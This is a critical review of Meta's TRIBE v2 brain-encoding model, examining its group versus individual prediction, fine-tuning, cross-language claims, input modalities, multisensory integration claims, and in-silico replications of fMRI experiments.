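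Rest periods in the HCP recordings may also have raised the score. Gruskin, Vieira and colleagues (2026), who used the same recordings in *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity*, report that 20 seconds of rest preceded each clip. They removed the rest periods and the first 20 seconds of every clip, because the brain's reaction to the start of a film would have distorted their measure of similarity between viewers. D'Ascoli and colleagues don't mention doing this. If they left the rest periods in, some of the 0.4 comes from the easy task of predicting when a film was on, although this would have raised the participants' scores too.

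The comparison shows that a researcher who wants to know the typical brain response to a new film would usually get a better estimate from TRIBE v2 than from scanning one volunteer. It also shows that what the model learned from 25 people carries over to hundreds of others, recorded on different scanners with different films and stories.

It does not show that the model predicts individuals well. In the example, a prediction that correlates at 0.4 with the shared response correlates with one new person's recording at only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. D'Ascoli and colleagues argue that the model is suitable for piloting studies because it predicts groups better than individuals. But any model that captures part of the shared response will predict groups better, since averages contain less noise.

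The numbers in the example are realistic. Ying and colleagues applied their model, without further training, to 20 people from the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database who had watched the same film. Its predictions correlated with each person's recording at 0.12 on average, about 55% of the noise ceiling, which implies a ceiling of a little over 0.2.

### Fine-tuning the model on one person

For the second test, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned TRIBE v2 on half of each participant's recordings, at most an hour, and tested it on the other half. The amount of data varied a lot between the studies. Dividing the total hours by the number of people gives these averages:

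| Dataset | Recording per person | Half used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | 112 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Le Petit Prince | 97 minutes | 48 minutes |
| HCP | 61 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Narratives | 27 minutes | 14 minutes |

Fine-tuning lasts for one epoch, so the model sees each recording only once. It adjusts the transformer as well as the final layer.

The size of the final layer creates a practical problem. With about 24 million weights per person, the layers for the 321 people in Narratives would have 7.6 billion in total. To save memory, the researchers use low-rank factorisation, which replaces a large matrix with the product of two smaller ones. They start from the unseen-subject layer, W, and approximate it as

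W ≈ A · U

where A has 1,152 × 128 weights and U has 128 × 20,484. The standard method for this, singular value decomposition, finds the 128 brain patterns that together reproduce the original layer most closely. The prediction for person s is then

ŷ_s(t) = h(t) · A · U_s

leaving out the constants. Everyone shares A, which reduces the latent vector h(t) from 1,152 numbers to 128. Each person has a separate copy of U, with 2.6 million weights, so the Narratives group needs about 840 million in total. All the copies start out identical, and fine-tuning moves each one towards its own person's recordings.

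The only reason D'Ascoli and colleagues give for this design is that it saves memory, but it may also reduce overfitting. Fourteen minutes of fMRI contain only 840 one-second samples, so fitting 128 personal weights per vertex is less likely to overfit than fitting 1,152.

Fine-tuning raised the encoding scores in all four studies. The resulting scores were two to four times as high as those of a linear model trained from scratch on the same person. The text doesn't give the scores, so the absolute differences could be small. If the linear model scored 0.03, a score four times as high would be 0.12.

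The linear model was also at a severe disadvantage. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, it had to learn about 40 million weights from at most an hour of data, whereas TRIBE v2 had already trained on data from 25 other people.

*RABBiT* includes a comparison with a stronger linear model, ridge regression on embeddings from a well-chosen layer of a speech network. The study used a 56-minute story and measured how much each method improved on RABBiT's prediction for an average listener:

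| Data from the new person | RABBiT, fine-tuned | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | +21% | −9% |
| 10 minutes | +31% | +4% |
| 20 minutes | +48% | +30% |
| 40 minutes | +56% | +47% |

After 40 minutes, RABBiT was only about 6% more accurate than ridge regression. RABBiT is a different model from TRIBE v2, and the study covered only speech, but the result suggests that TRIBE v2's two- to four-fold advantage would shrink against a well-fitted linear model.

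Linear models can learn from other people too. In *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, Tang and Huth (2026) trained models on many hours of data from previous participants, then transferred them to a new person by aligning that person's brain responses with the previous participants' responses to a small set of stimuli. These models were more accurate than models trained only on the same small amount of data from the new person. For TRIBE v2, the fairest comparison would be with a linear model that was also trained on the 25 people before being fine-tuned on the new person. D'Ascoli and colleagues tested the linear model without any data from the new person and trained from scratch on that person's data, but they didn't test it with fine-tuning.

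It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from adapting to each participant. The memory problem arises only when the model must hold many people's final layers at once, so the researchers probably fine-tuned all the participants in a study together. In that case, the shared transformer could also adapt to the study's scanner and type of material. Predicting one participant's responses with another's final layer would separate these effects, since only the improvement specific to that participant should disappear.

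Other models give evidence for both explanations. Ying and colleagues adapted an AI model's internal weights using data from three of the Courtois participants, then fitted only a new final layer for the fourth. The adaptation improved predictions for the fourth person 97% as much as for people in the training data, so the improvement came almost entirely from features people share. Fine-tuning RABBiT, however, helped most in the higher language areas, where listeners differ most, so its gains there probably reflect real differences between people.

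### Does it work in new languages?

In its announcement, Meta says that TRIBE v2 makes zero-shot predictions for "new subjects, languages, and tasks". The paper's abstract mentions new stimuli, tasks and subjects, but not new languages.

The Little Prince recordings could test the claim. For *Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus*, Li, Bhattasali and colleagues (2022) scanned 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers while they listened to the book in their native language. D'Ascoli and colleagues appear to have used all three groups. They report 112 people and 4.8 hours of audio, which match the combined size of the groups and the total length of the three audiobooks (94, 99 and 97 minutes).

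63 of the participants heard a language other than English, while the podcasts, films and television in the training data were in English. But d'Ascoli and colleagues don't report separate results for each language, so the English speakers alone could account for a good overall score.

Separate scores for each language would still need careful interpretation. The auditory cortex responds to the loudness and rhythm of speech in any language, so a model could predict some of the response to Chinese without capturing what the words mean. Scores in the language areas would be more informative. All the scores would also need a correction for group size, because an average over 28 French speakers is noisier than one over 49 English speakers.

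D'Ascoli and colleagues could also have tested the model on French when they simulated several experiments whose original sentences were in French, but they translated the sentences into English first.

The first TRIBE scored above its average for unfamiliar productions on *Passe-partout*, a Quebec children's programme made in French. This is only a hint of how well the model handles French speech, because the pictures could also have helped it predict the responses.

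Some transfer between languages is likely. Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 was trained on more than 143 languages, and other encoding models built on multilingual networks have predicted brain responses in languages they weren't trained on, even ones from different language families. The published results for TRIBE v2 neither confirm nor contradict Meta's claim.

### Whose brains does the model represent?

The recordings come from healthy adult volunteers, many of them young. In the Little Prince study, the average ages of the English, Chinese and French groups were 21, 19 and 24. All of these participants were right-handed. This matters for a model of language because left-handed people are more likely than right-handed people to process language mainly in the right hemisphere.

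A large sample makes the group response less noisy, but the sample can still be unrepresentative. The HCP participants were between 22 and 36 years old. According to Gruskin and colleagues, of the 178 people who completed every film session, 87.6% described themselves as White and 170 were twins.

The recordings include no children or patients. D'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that TRIBE v2 models a "static, adult brain state" and name development and disease as goals for future work. Meta's announcement nevertheless presents the model as a way to speed up the treatment of neurological disorders. Fine-tuning could make this more practical, because standard encoding models need many hours of scanning from each person, which Tang and Huth note limits their clinical use. But a method tested on healthy students may not work for someone whose brain has reorganised after a stroke.

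The unseen-subject layer also can't capture real differences between viewers, even among people who resemble the volunteers. The worked example treated everything viewers don't share as noise, including these differences. Gruskin and colleagues found that identical twins' responses to the HCP clips were 59% more similar than those of unrelated people, and 24% more similar than those of fraternal twins. Random noise would not produce this pattern. Part of the effect came from where in the cortex people processed the same information, which a single map for everyone can't show.

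Differences in opinion can matter too. Gruskin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with similar political views had more similar brain responses to relevant videos. Suppose a campaign advertisement raises the signal at one vertex by 1 unit in half of its viewers and lowers it by 1 unit in the other half. The group response there is zero, so a perfect prediction of it would also be zero, even though every viewer's signal changed.

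## What does each of the three inputs contribute?

To measure how much each input matters, d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained the first TRIBE on one, two or all three of them. They published these encoding scores, averaged over the four Courtois participants:

| Inputs | Encoding score |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.22 |
| Audio | 0.24 |
| Video | 0.25 |
| Text and video (the best pair) | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.31 |

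Adding audio to text and video raised the score by only 0.01, even though audio alone reached 0.24. If audio predicted a part of the signal that the other two inputs missed, the shares of variance would add up, and the full model would score at least √(0.30² + 0.24²) ≈ 0.38. Text and video can therefore predict most of what audio can. This makes sense for text, which is a transcript of the soundtrack, so both change whenever someone starts or stops talking. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which combined audio features with features for meaning, reports a similar overlap. Outside areas such as the auditory cortex, the two kinds of features jointly accounted for most of the explained variance, and audio alone added little.

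An input's contribution depends on what other inputs the model already has, so the gain of 0.01 doesn't mean that sound is unimportant. The transcript can be the redundant input instead. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier encoding model in which subtitles added nothing to the features from video and sound, possibly because the soundtrack already contains the spoken words.

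D'Ascoli and colleagues later repeated the test with TRIBE v2, again on the Courtois data. The inputs ranked in the same order, with text lowest, then audio, then video, and each scored significantly below the full model. The paper shows the values only in a chart. The ranking applies to sitcoms and films, and would change for a podcast, which has no video.

### Where each input predicts best

Both versions of TRIBE produced similar maps of which input best predicts responses in each part of the cortex. Audio is the best predictor near the auditory cortex, and video is the best in the occipital cortex at the back of the head and in the parietal cortex above it. Text is the best in the language areas and much of the prefrontal cortex.

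The researchers made the two maps differently. For the first TRIBE, they took the trained three-input model, set two of the inputs to zero and mapped the scores for one participant. For TRIBE v2, they trained a separate model on each input and averaged the scores over four participants. The second method is fairer, because a model trained on all three inputs may predict poorly from one alone for reasons unrelated to the brain. Both methods show the same broad pattern, which makes it more credible.

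The maps don't show how far the best input is ahead of the others. A location where text scores 0.10 and the others score 0.09 gets the same colour as one where text scores 0.30 and the others score 0.

### What audio and text may be picking up

D'Ascoli and colleagues write that text "presumably contains the most semantic information", which would explain why it predicts responses in the prefrontal cortex better than video or audio does. But text and audio embeddings also contain information about speech that is much simpler than meaning.

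Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues measured how much such information matters in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (2025; final version in *PLOS Computational Biology*, October 2026). Nine people with epilepsy listened to 30 minutes of a podcast while 1,268 electrodes inside their skulls recorded brain activity. The researchers predicted these recordings from the embeddings of three speech models (Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM) and from six sets of interpretable features. Two sets described the sound itself, and the other four described whether anyone was speaking, the phonemes, the grammar and the meaning of the words.

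They then calculated how much of the explained variance the two sources had in common:

shared = R²(speech model) + R²(interpretable features) − R²(both together)

Suppose a speech model explains 10% of the variance at an electrode, the interpretable features explain 9%, and both together explain 11.5%. The shared part is 7.5%, so the interpretable features can account for three-quarters of what the speech model explains.

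The shared part made up more than 95% of the variance explained by the earliest layers of the speech models, and more than 75% in the latest layers. The remainder grew with model size and was largest in the superior temporal and inferior frontal gyri, which handle higher-level aspects of speech. The comparison also included features for meaning, which came from GPT-4's answers to 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, so these results don't show that the match comes only from loudness and rhythm.

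TRIBE v2's audio network, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, is also a speech model, and the released version of TRIBE v2 appears to use only the upper half of the network's layers. If the finding from Shimizu and colleagues carries over, familiar properties of speech account for most of the audio score even in those layers. The exact share could differ, because they tested other speech models on one podcast, using electrodes that follow much faster changes than fMRI.

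The text score has a similar problem, because the text embeddings also reflect when and how fast people talk. A text-only model can therefore predict some of the signal without using the meaning of the words. Shimizu and colleagues cite earlier work on the language model GPT2-XL, in which simple factors such as word rate and position explained most of the match between the model and brain responses.

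D'Ascoli and colleagues have some evidence that meaning matters. The text-only version of the first TRIBE kept improving as they gave Llama more context, up to 1,024 words. They conclude that the model captures meaning well beyond the sentence. But a longer context also carries more information about how far a scan has progressed, so some of the improvement may have come from predicting slow drifts that were still in its training data.

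D'Ascoli and colleagues don't report results for a version of TRIBE v2 trained only on loudness, phonemes and word rate. Comparing the full model with that version would show how much the embeddings add beyond those features.

### The gain from combining inputs

For each location, the researchers also compared the full model with the best of the three single-input models. In TRIBE v2, the full model scored up to 50% higher around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, with smaller gains in the prefrontal cortex. In the first TRIBE, the gain was up to 30% in similar areas. Both percentages are relative, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 counts as 50%. They are also the largest gains among many noisy measurements, so they are partly due to chance.

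The first TRIBE predicted responses in the primary visual cortex better from video alone than from all three inputs. D'Ascoli and colleagues attribute this to the area's specificity to visual features. Audio and text carry little information about edges and contrast, so they may only have added noise for the network to fit. Modality dropout may also have contributed, since it removed video from some of the full model's training examples but never from the video-only model's.

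### Does the gain show that the brain combines the senses?

D'Ascoli and colleagues write that the gains show the model "effectively captures interactions between modalities". They also present a colour map in which, they say, the mixing of colours "quantifies multisensory integration", the brain's combining of information from different senses. Neither result is enough to support these claims.

On the colour map, text is red, audio is green and video is blue, so a location that both text and audio predict well looks yellow. Much of the superior temporal lobe is yellow. But the participants heard the dialogue and never read the transcript, so text and audio both describe what they heard. Yellow even appears in parts of the fluid-filled ventricles.

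The mixture of video and audio covers much of the visual cortex and the hippocampus, but audio embeddings can help predict even a purely visual response, because the pictures and sounds of a film tend to change together. For example, when a door slams on screen, its sound can help predict the response to seeing it. In *A modality-independent proto-organization of human multisensory areas*, Setti, Handjaras and colleagues (2023) analysed the film *101 Dalmatians* and found hundreds of stretches in which pictures and sounds changed together, lasting from tenths of a second to several minutes.

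The 50% gain has the same weakness. Suppose a region responds only to how angry a voice sounds. The soundtrack, the speaker's face and the words each allow a rough estimate of this. If each estimate is the true response plus an independent error with five times its variance, one estimate correlates with the response at

1 / √(1 + 5) ≈ 0.41

Averaging all three cuts the variance of the error to a third, and the correlation rises to

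1 / √(1 + 5/3) ≈ 0.61

That is a 50% gain in a region that processes only sound. Scanner noise would lower both correlations by the same factor, so the percentage gain would not change.

Other researchers have used stricter comparisons. In *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024), Subramaniam and colleagues recorded from electrodes in seven young people with epilepsy as they watched films. They compared two image networks with the same architecture and training dataset, only one of which had also learned from text. The network that had learned from text predicted the recordings better at 141 of 1,090 sites, or 13%. A further test required a multimodal network to predict the recordings better than vision and language features that the researchers had simply joined together.

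In *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli*, Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025) took a multimodal network's embeddings of the Courtois films and used a linear model to remove whatever could be predicted from a video-only or audio-only network. The remainder still predicted activity in visual and language regions, so the multimodal embeddings contained extra information, although a linear method can miss some of the overlap.

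A comparable test for TRIBE v2 would fit the best weighted sum of the three single-input models' predictions at each vertex. If the full model predicted responses better than this sum, interactions between the inputs would matter for the prediction. But those interactions could be in the film rather than in how the brain combines the inputs. For example, the words "great job" and the speaker's face can together indicate a sarcastic tone of voice, so a region that responds only to tone would still be easier to predict from the words and face together.

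### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

Telling the two explanations apart requires recordings in which sight and sound vary separately. Setti and colleagues took a step towards this by playing *101 Dalmatians* to three groups of ten people, one with sound and picture, one with only sound and one with only picture. In the superior temporal cortex and at the temporal-parietal-occipital junction, where TRIBE v2 gains most, activity in the sound-only group correlated with activity in the picture-only group. This correlation was at most 0.21, compared with 0.45 among people who had both sound and picture. Parts of these regions also responded similarly in people born blind who heard the film and people born deaf who watched it.

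The regions therefore follow the film through either sense, but they may not combine the two. *Multisensory Interplay Reveals Crossmodal Influences on ‘Sensory-Specific’ Brain Regions, Neural Responses* (Driver and Noesselt, 2008) points out that a single voxel can contain separate groups of neurons for each sense. Suppose a voxel's response is 1 to the sound alone, 1 to the picture alone and 2 to both together. It passes a common test for multisensory regions, which requires the response to both to be larger than the response to either alone. Yet two separate groups of neurons would produce the same responses. Requiring a response above 2 would rule this out, but it would also miss many neurons that do combine the senses, because their response to both is often just the sum of their responses to each.

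A better experiment would keep the amount of sound and picture the same and change how they relate. People would watch scenes with the original soundtrack, with the same soundtrack delayed by a few seconds, and with a soundtrack from another scene. If a region has separate groups of neurons for sound and picture, its response should be the sum of its responses to each alone, whether or not they match. If the region combines them, its response should depend on whether they match. The experiment would also have to control for attention, since a mismatch is distracting. TRIBE v2 could predict the outcome, but only recordings from people could show whether the region combines sound and picture.

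A cheaper design uses existing recordings. In *Naturalistic Movie Viewing Reveals a Distributed Network Supporting Audiovisual Speech Processing*, Smith, O'Leary and Peelle (2026) studied 38 people from the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database, one of TRIBE v2's test sets. They marked whether the speaker's mouth was clearly visible for every word in two films, and accounted for differences in brightness, motion and the number of faces. Words with a visible speaker produced a stronger response in a mostly left-sided network that included the angular gyrus, close to where TRIBE v2 gains most. The areas with this extra response overlapped much less between the two films than the areas that responded to speech in general. Words with and without a visible speaker may also differ in other ways, such as how emotional the scene is.

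### Five networks in the final layer

D'Ascoli and colleagues also looked for familiar brain networks inside TRIBE v2. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which approximates the 1,152 brain maps in the unseen-subject layer as mixtures of a few underlying maps,

W ≈ M · S

where W is the layer, S contains the underlying maps and M gives the amount of each in the mixtures. The method makes the components as statistically independent as possible. The researchers asked for five, and each resembled a known system: the primary auditory cortex, the language network, a motion-sensitive area, the visual system and the default mode network, a set of regions that are most active when people rest or let their minds wander.

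To check the resemblance, the researchers used Neurosynth, a tool that pools published studies to make a brain map for a keyword. They chose the keywords "primary auditory", "language", "motion", "default network" and "visual", and each component correlated strongly with only one of the five maps.

This shows that the layer reflects the large-scale organisation of the cortex, although nobody gave the model labels for these networks. It is weaker evidence that the model learned what the networks do. The researchers don't say how they chose the keywords, or whether four or ten components would have matched as well. Ranking every Neurosynth keyword for each component would be a stricter test. Researchers have also long found these networks by applying ICA to fMRI scans of people at rest, so any layer trained to reproduce fMRI might contain them, including the one in the linear baseline.

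Unrelated brain maps can also correlate strongly by chance because they are smooth. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, guards against this with a spin test. The test rotates one map around the cortical surface many times, which preserves its smoothness, and counts how often a rotated map fits as well as the original. D'Ascoli and colleagues report only plain correlations.

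Strawa also tested the motion response directly by giving TRIBE v2 videos of moving and static dots. Of the 1% of vertices that responded most strongly to motion, 22% were in MT+, the brain's main motion area, which makes up only 0.42% of the cortex. The effect passed the spin test, so it is better evidence than the ICA map that the model links motion to the right place. The videos had a silent soundtrack, and when Strawa removed it, the share in MT+ fell from 22% to 10.7%. This shows that TRIBE v2 responds differently to silence and to missing audio.

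## Can it stand in for experiments on people?

Strawa's test with moving dots was an in-silico experiment, in which researchers feed stimuli to the model instead of showing them to people, then analyse the predictions as if they were recordings. Meta presents this as a main use of TRIBE v2, saying it lets researchers test hypotheses about the brain "without the need for human subjects in every experiment".

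### The face and place test

D'Ascoli and colleagues tried the method on experiments from Individual Brain Charting (IBC), a dataset of fMRI recordings from a set of classic tests. Many of these are localisers, simple experiments that show which part of the brain handles a task such as recognising faces.

For the visual test, the researchers turned each of IBC's own images, which included faces, places, bodies and written characters, into a one-second still video. They fed these to TRIBE v2 in random order, one every eight seconds, and used the unseen-subject layer to predict an average person's response. The predicted response in the visual cortex peaked five seconds after each image, as a measured response would in a scanner. The five-second offset used in training largely builds this timing into the model.

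The researchers then took the predicted response to each category at five seconds and subtracted the average response to the other categories. At vertex v, the contrast for category k is

C_k(v) = ŷ_k(v) − average of ŷ_j(v) over all other categories j

With invented numbers for two vertices, the calculation for faces looks like this:

| Predicted response at five seconds | Vertex in the face area | Vertex in the place area |
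|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Places | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Bodies | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Written characters | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Average of the other three | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Contrast for faces | 0.22 | −0.20 |

Repeating this at all 20,484 vertices gives a contrast map, which the researchers compared with the map measured in IBC's participants. The eight-second gap is shorter than the 12 to 15 seconds the blood response takes to fade, so each prediction also contains traces of the previous image. The random order spreads these traces roughly evenly over the categories, so they mostly cancel in the subtraction.

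The paper describes the last step in two ways. The methods section gives the subtraction above, while a figure caption describes a general linear model, which fits an expected response curve to the whole time series and divides each contrast by its uncertainty to get a z-score. The two methods should highlight similar brain areas. However, z-scores from TRIBE v2's predictions are on a different scale from those measured in people, because the predictions contain no scanner noise.

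### Which areas the model recovered

The predicted maps showed the expected areas for all four categories: the fusiform face area for faces, the parahippocampal place area for places, the extrastriate body area for bodies and the visual word-form area for written characters. This is a success because the model had trained on films, clips and podcasts, not on flashed pictures, and was given no labels showing which images contained faces.

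To measure how well the predicted and measured maps matched, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged each map within 360 parcels and correlated the averages. They report that the correlation was significant, but give its values only in a figure. Such a correlation mainly reflects the broad pattern across the cortex. The face area is only 2 of the 360 parcels, one in each hemisphere, so a predicted map could miss it completely and still correlate well with the measured one. The figure therefore also marks the most relevant parcels in colour.

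It is unclear which parcels the researchers used for the place area and the word-form area. The paper names nine regions but lists only eight atlas labels, which leaves only PH for these two. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* uses three other parcels for the place area, so PH probably stands for the word-form area.

### The language tests

The researchers also simulated five language contrasts. They had to change most of the original experiments to do so:

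| Contrast | What TRIBE v2 received | Where the predicted difference appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Film scenes with and without speech | Scenes from the training corpus, because the original film was unavailable | Mainly the auditory association cortex, less in the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area |
| Speech and natural sounds | Sound clips, eight seconds apart | The same areas |
| Emotional and physical pain | French sentences, translated into English and spoken by a synthetic voice | Temporo-parietal junction and middle temporal gyrus |
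| Sentences and word lists | The same treatment | More in the left hemisphere, and in areas for meaning such as the temporo-parietal junction |
| Complex and simple sentences | The same treatment | More in the left hemisphere, and in areas for grammar such as Broca's area |

These are the regions we would expect from earlier research, but some of the tests show more than others. The first test is the weakest because its replacement scenes came from the Courtois recordings, and the model had probably already learned from people's responses to many of them. It is also easy for TRIBE v2 to distinguish speech from no speech, since its text input is zero whenever nobody is talking.

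Translation probably matters little for the pain test, because a sentence about grief is still about grief in English. It matters more for the test of complex sentences, because a construction that is complex in French may be simple in English. The paper doesn't report checking whether the translations kept the difference in complexity.

In the original experiment comparing sentences with word lists, participants read the words, while the model received speech. Subtracting one condition from the other removes most of the effect of using speech, since both conditions use the same voice, but intonation and rhythm don't cancel in the same way. A synthetic voice tends to read a sentence as a connected phrase and a list as separate items, so some of the predicted difference between conditions could come from how the words sound, a cue the participants didn't have.

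### Why known effects are an easy test

Researchers use localisers because they produce large effects in almost everyone. Localisers also test responses to things that are common in the training data, such as faces and speech. *Friends* consists largely of people talking in rooms, so the training data included thousands of examples of both. A new hypothesis is more likely to concern a small effect, or a combination of conditions that rarely occurs in films.

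These tests also cover only effects that exist, so they show how often the model finds a real effect but not how often it predicts one where people show none. D'Ascoli and colleagues don't say how they chose these experiments from the IBC battery, or whether they tried any others that failed.

The model fails on some effects that are just as well established. In November 2026, Strawa tested it on two kinds of map that textbooks describe in the sensory cortex. The early visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, and the primary auditory cortex contains a map of pitch, with the preferred pitch changing gradually from one end to the other. Strawa used the standard stimuli for measuring these maps, such as rotating wedges, expanding rings and sweeps of tones over five octaves.

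To check that the analysis could find a map, Strawa first ran it on a simulated model with maps built into it:

| Test | Simulated model with maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger response to the opposite side of the visual field (effect size) | 2.73 | 0.05 |
| Match with the human map of angles in the visual field (correlation) | 0.997 | −0.02 |
| Range of preferred pitches in the auditory cortex (octaves) | 2.0 | 0.14 |
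| Stronger response to motion in MT+ (effect size) | 3.95 | 4.31 |

TRIBE v2 reproduces the motion response but neither the visual map nor the auditory map. The missing visual map was predictable, because the video embeddings are averages over the whole image. The missing auditory map is harder to explain, since nothing in the model averages over pitch like that. Strawa suggests the cause may be the training sounds, the audio embeddings or the way the model combines them. The mesh also has only about 45 vertices in the primary auditory cortex, which makes a fine gradient hard to detect.

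Strawa's test with the rings shows how a simulated experiment can mislead. In people, the visual cortex also maps distance from the centre of gaze. With the original rings, the model's predicted map didn't match the human one (correlation −0.13). When Strawa redrew the rings at other sizes, or kept their area constant, the correlation rose to between 0.44 and 0.76 and became statistically significant. A researcher who had tried only the largest rings would have reported a successful replication. Strawa attributes the higher correlations to general properties of the images that change with the rings, since the model showed no other sign of representing where things were.

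### Repeating a study of charts

In September 2026, Nasirzadeh Orang and While tested the model on material unlike anything in its training data (*Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*). They repeated part of an experiment by Walden and colleagues, who had scanned 20 people answering questions about bubble charts, which show each observation as a separate mark, and surface charts, which show the data as a three-dimensional landscape. Walden and colleagues had reported which brain regions responded more strongly to each kind of chart.

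Nasirzadeh Orang and While obtained the original charts, 60 matched pairs in colour and 60 in greyscale, and turned each chart into a three-second silent video. They subtracted the predicted response to the bubble chart from the response to the surface chart and averaged the differences over the pairs. Then they checked whether the average difference had the right sign in each cortical region that Walden and colleagues had reported. The model got 7 of 9 regions right for the colour charts and 4 of 5 for the greyscale ones, or 11 of 14 in total.

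Guessing each direction by flipping a coin would give 7 correct answers on average. The probability of getting at least 11 is

(364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 470 / 16,384 ≈ 2.9%

where the four numbers count the ways to get exactly 11, 12, 13 and 14 right. The true probability is probably higher, because the 14 results aren't independent. Some regions appear in both experiments, and the left and right fusiform cortex usually respond alike.

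The model was also more accurate in some regions than in others. It got 7 of 8 directions right in the occipital and fusiform regions, which process images, but only 4 of 6 in the other regions. Random guessing would do at least as well as 4 of 6 about a third of the time. The difference may be due to the participants working out answers to questions, while the model received only the charts. Some of the predicted differences were also tiny. In the left middle frontal gyrus they were about 0.01, whereas predictions for an ordinary film clip mostly ranged from −0.35 to 0.54.

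The study therefore gives modest evidence that TRIBE v2 can predict which of two unfamiliar images produces the stronger response in a visual region. It doesn't show that the model predicts the size of the difference correctly. Nasirzadeh Orang and While compared only the regions with reported effects, so the study also doesn't show that the model predicts no difference in regions where people showed none.

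### Designing images with the model

Researchers can also use the model to create images that target a chosen brain area, as *Feature Visualization* does for seven visual areas. The method starts with random images and adjusts them to raise the predicted activity in the target area relative to the rest of the cortex.

The images for the face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. Those for the motion area MT contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the images were still. The images for the place area showed only parallel lines, with no recognisable scene. From the first visual area, V1, to V4, the patterns became larger and more complex, as expected from the areas' known preferences. The published grid of images makes the results look slightly better than they were, because the researchers replaced one of the five face-area images with the clearest face their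 method had produced.

The best image generated for the face area had a predicted response of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face. The higher prediction probably comes from a quirk of the networks, rather than from an image that would excite the real face area four times as strongly as the photograph. Image-recognition networks are known to produce extreme outputs for some patterns that don't look like anything natural, and the study calls its images adversarial. Nobody has reported showing them to people in a scanner. Until someone does, it would be safer to use the model to choose among natural images than to create new ones.

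### Synthetic responses for training image decoders

A decoder that identifies what a person is looking at needs thousands of examples of that person's brain responses. In *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (June 2026), Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions could replace some of those examples. They work at Meta, and several of them also built TRIBE v2, so the test isn't independent, but they scored the decoders on real recordings.

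The researchers used two datasets with four people each. The Natural Scenes Dataset, recorded at 7 tesla, had 9,000 training images per person, and BOLD5000, recorded at 3 tesla, had about 4,800. They kept between 10% and 100% of the real responses and added up to 16 times as many synthetic ones, which TRIBE v2 had predicted for new photographs. They then trained a decoder, a ridge regression, to turn a brain response into an image embedding. For each test recording, the decoder ranked all the test images by how well they matched its output, and the result counted as a success if the right image was among the top ten.

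The synthetic responses helped most when real ones were scarce. With a tenth of the real data and eight times as many synthetic responses, accuracy on the Natural Scenes Dataset rose by 53%. The largest gain in the study was 68%. The savings in scanning time were also large:

| Dataset | All real data | Real data needed to match it with synthetic responses added |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset | 10 hours | 7 hours |
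| BOLD5000 | 13.3 hours | 4 hours |

These results are for ridge regression. A deeper neural network gained less and still needed about 90% of the real data to match its full score.

Two controls show that the predicted responses contain useful information about the images. Accuracy fell when the predictions were replaced with random noise, and also when they were shuffled so that each photograph was paired with the response to another. The second control matters more because it leaves the predictions themselves unchanged and removes only their link to the right image. Averaged over the amounts of added data that the researchers compared, correctly matched predictions did better for each of the eight people.

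The method barely worked without any real recordings. A ridge decoder trained only on synthetic responses performed at chance on the Natural Scenes Dataset and slightly above it on BOLD5000. The deeper network was above chance on both. Too many synthetic responses could also lower accuracy, and the best amount depended on the dataset and the decoder. Because the synthetic responses are predictions for an average person, the decoder probably learns from them how responses differ between images in general, and learns from the real recordings how one particular brain is laid out.

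### From predicted brain responses to behaviour

Some developers hope to use TRIBE v2 to predict which videos people will like or remember. For this to work, the model has to predict the brain response, and the brain response has to predict the behaviour. Two studies from July 2026 tested both steps together.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, compared the predictions with YouTube's graph of the most-replayed moments in a video. They ran the released model on the first minute of 48 popular videos. For each second, they calculated the overall strength of the predicted response,

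e(t) = √[ (1/N) · Σ_v ŷ_v(t)² ]

where N is the number of vertices. Viewers often replay the start of a video, and predicted responses often weaken as a clip goes on. To keep these trends from producing a correlation by themselves, Sahu and Pandey fitted a parabola to each curve and correlated what was left.

The average correlation was 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The soundtrack's loudness did about as well, at 0.04. Sahu and Pandey estimate that a perfect predictor could have reached about 0.9, so noise in the replay graphs can't explain the weak result. Looking at separate brain networks didn't help.

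Sahu and Pandey also tried a more flexible method, training a ridge regression to predict the replay curve from the whole predicted brain map. On videos left out of the training, it got a correlation of 0.47, but this reflected the shape that replay curves tend to share and contained no information about the individual videos. Removing a parabola takes out only part of that shape, and the regression could learn the rest from the other videos. When Sahu and Pandey ignored the brain maps and predicted the average curve of the other videos, they also got 0.47. When they replaced the parabola with a more flexible curve, the regression's correlation fell to 0.14, and its predictions matched unrelated videos just as well, at 0.15.

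This doesn't show that TRIBE v2 predicted the brain responses incorrectly, because nobody scanned people watching these videos. Real fMRI might not have predicted the replays either. The released model also doesn't cover the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain structure whose measured activity predicted the popularity of songs and crowdfunding projects in earlier research.

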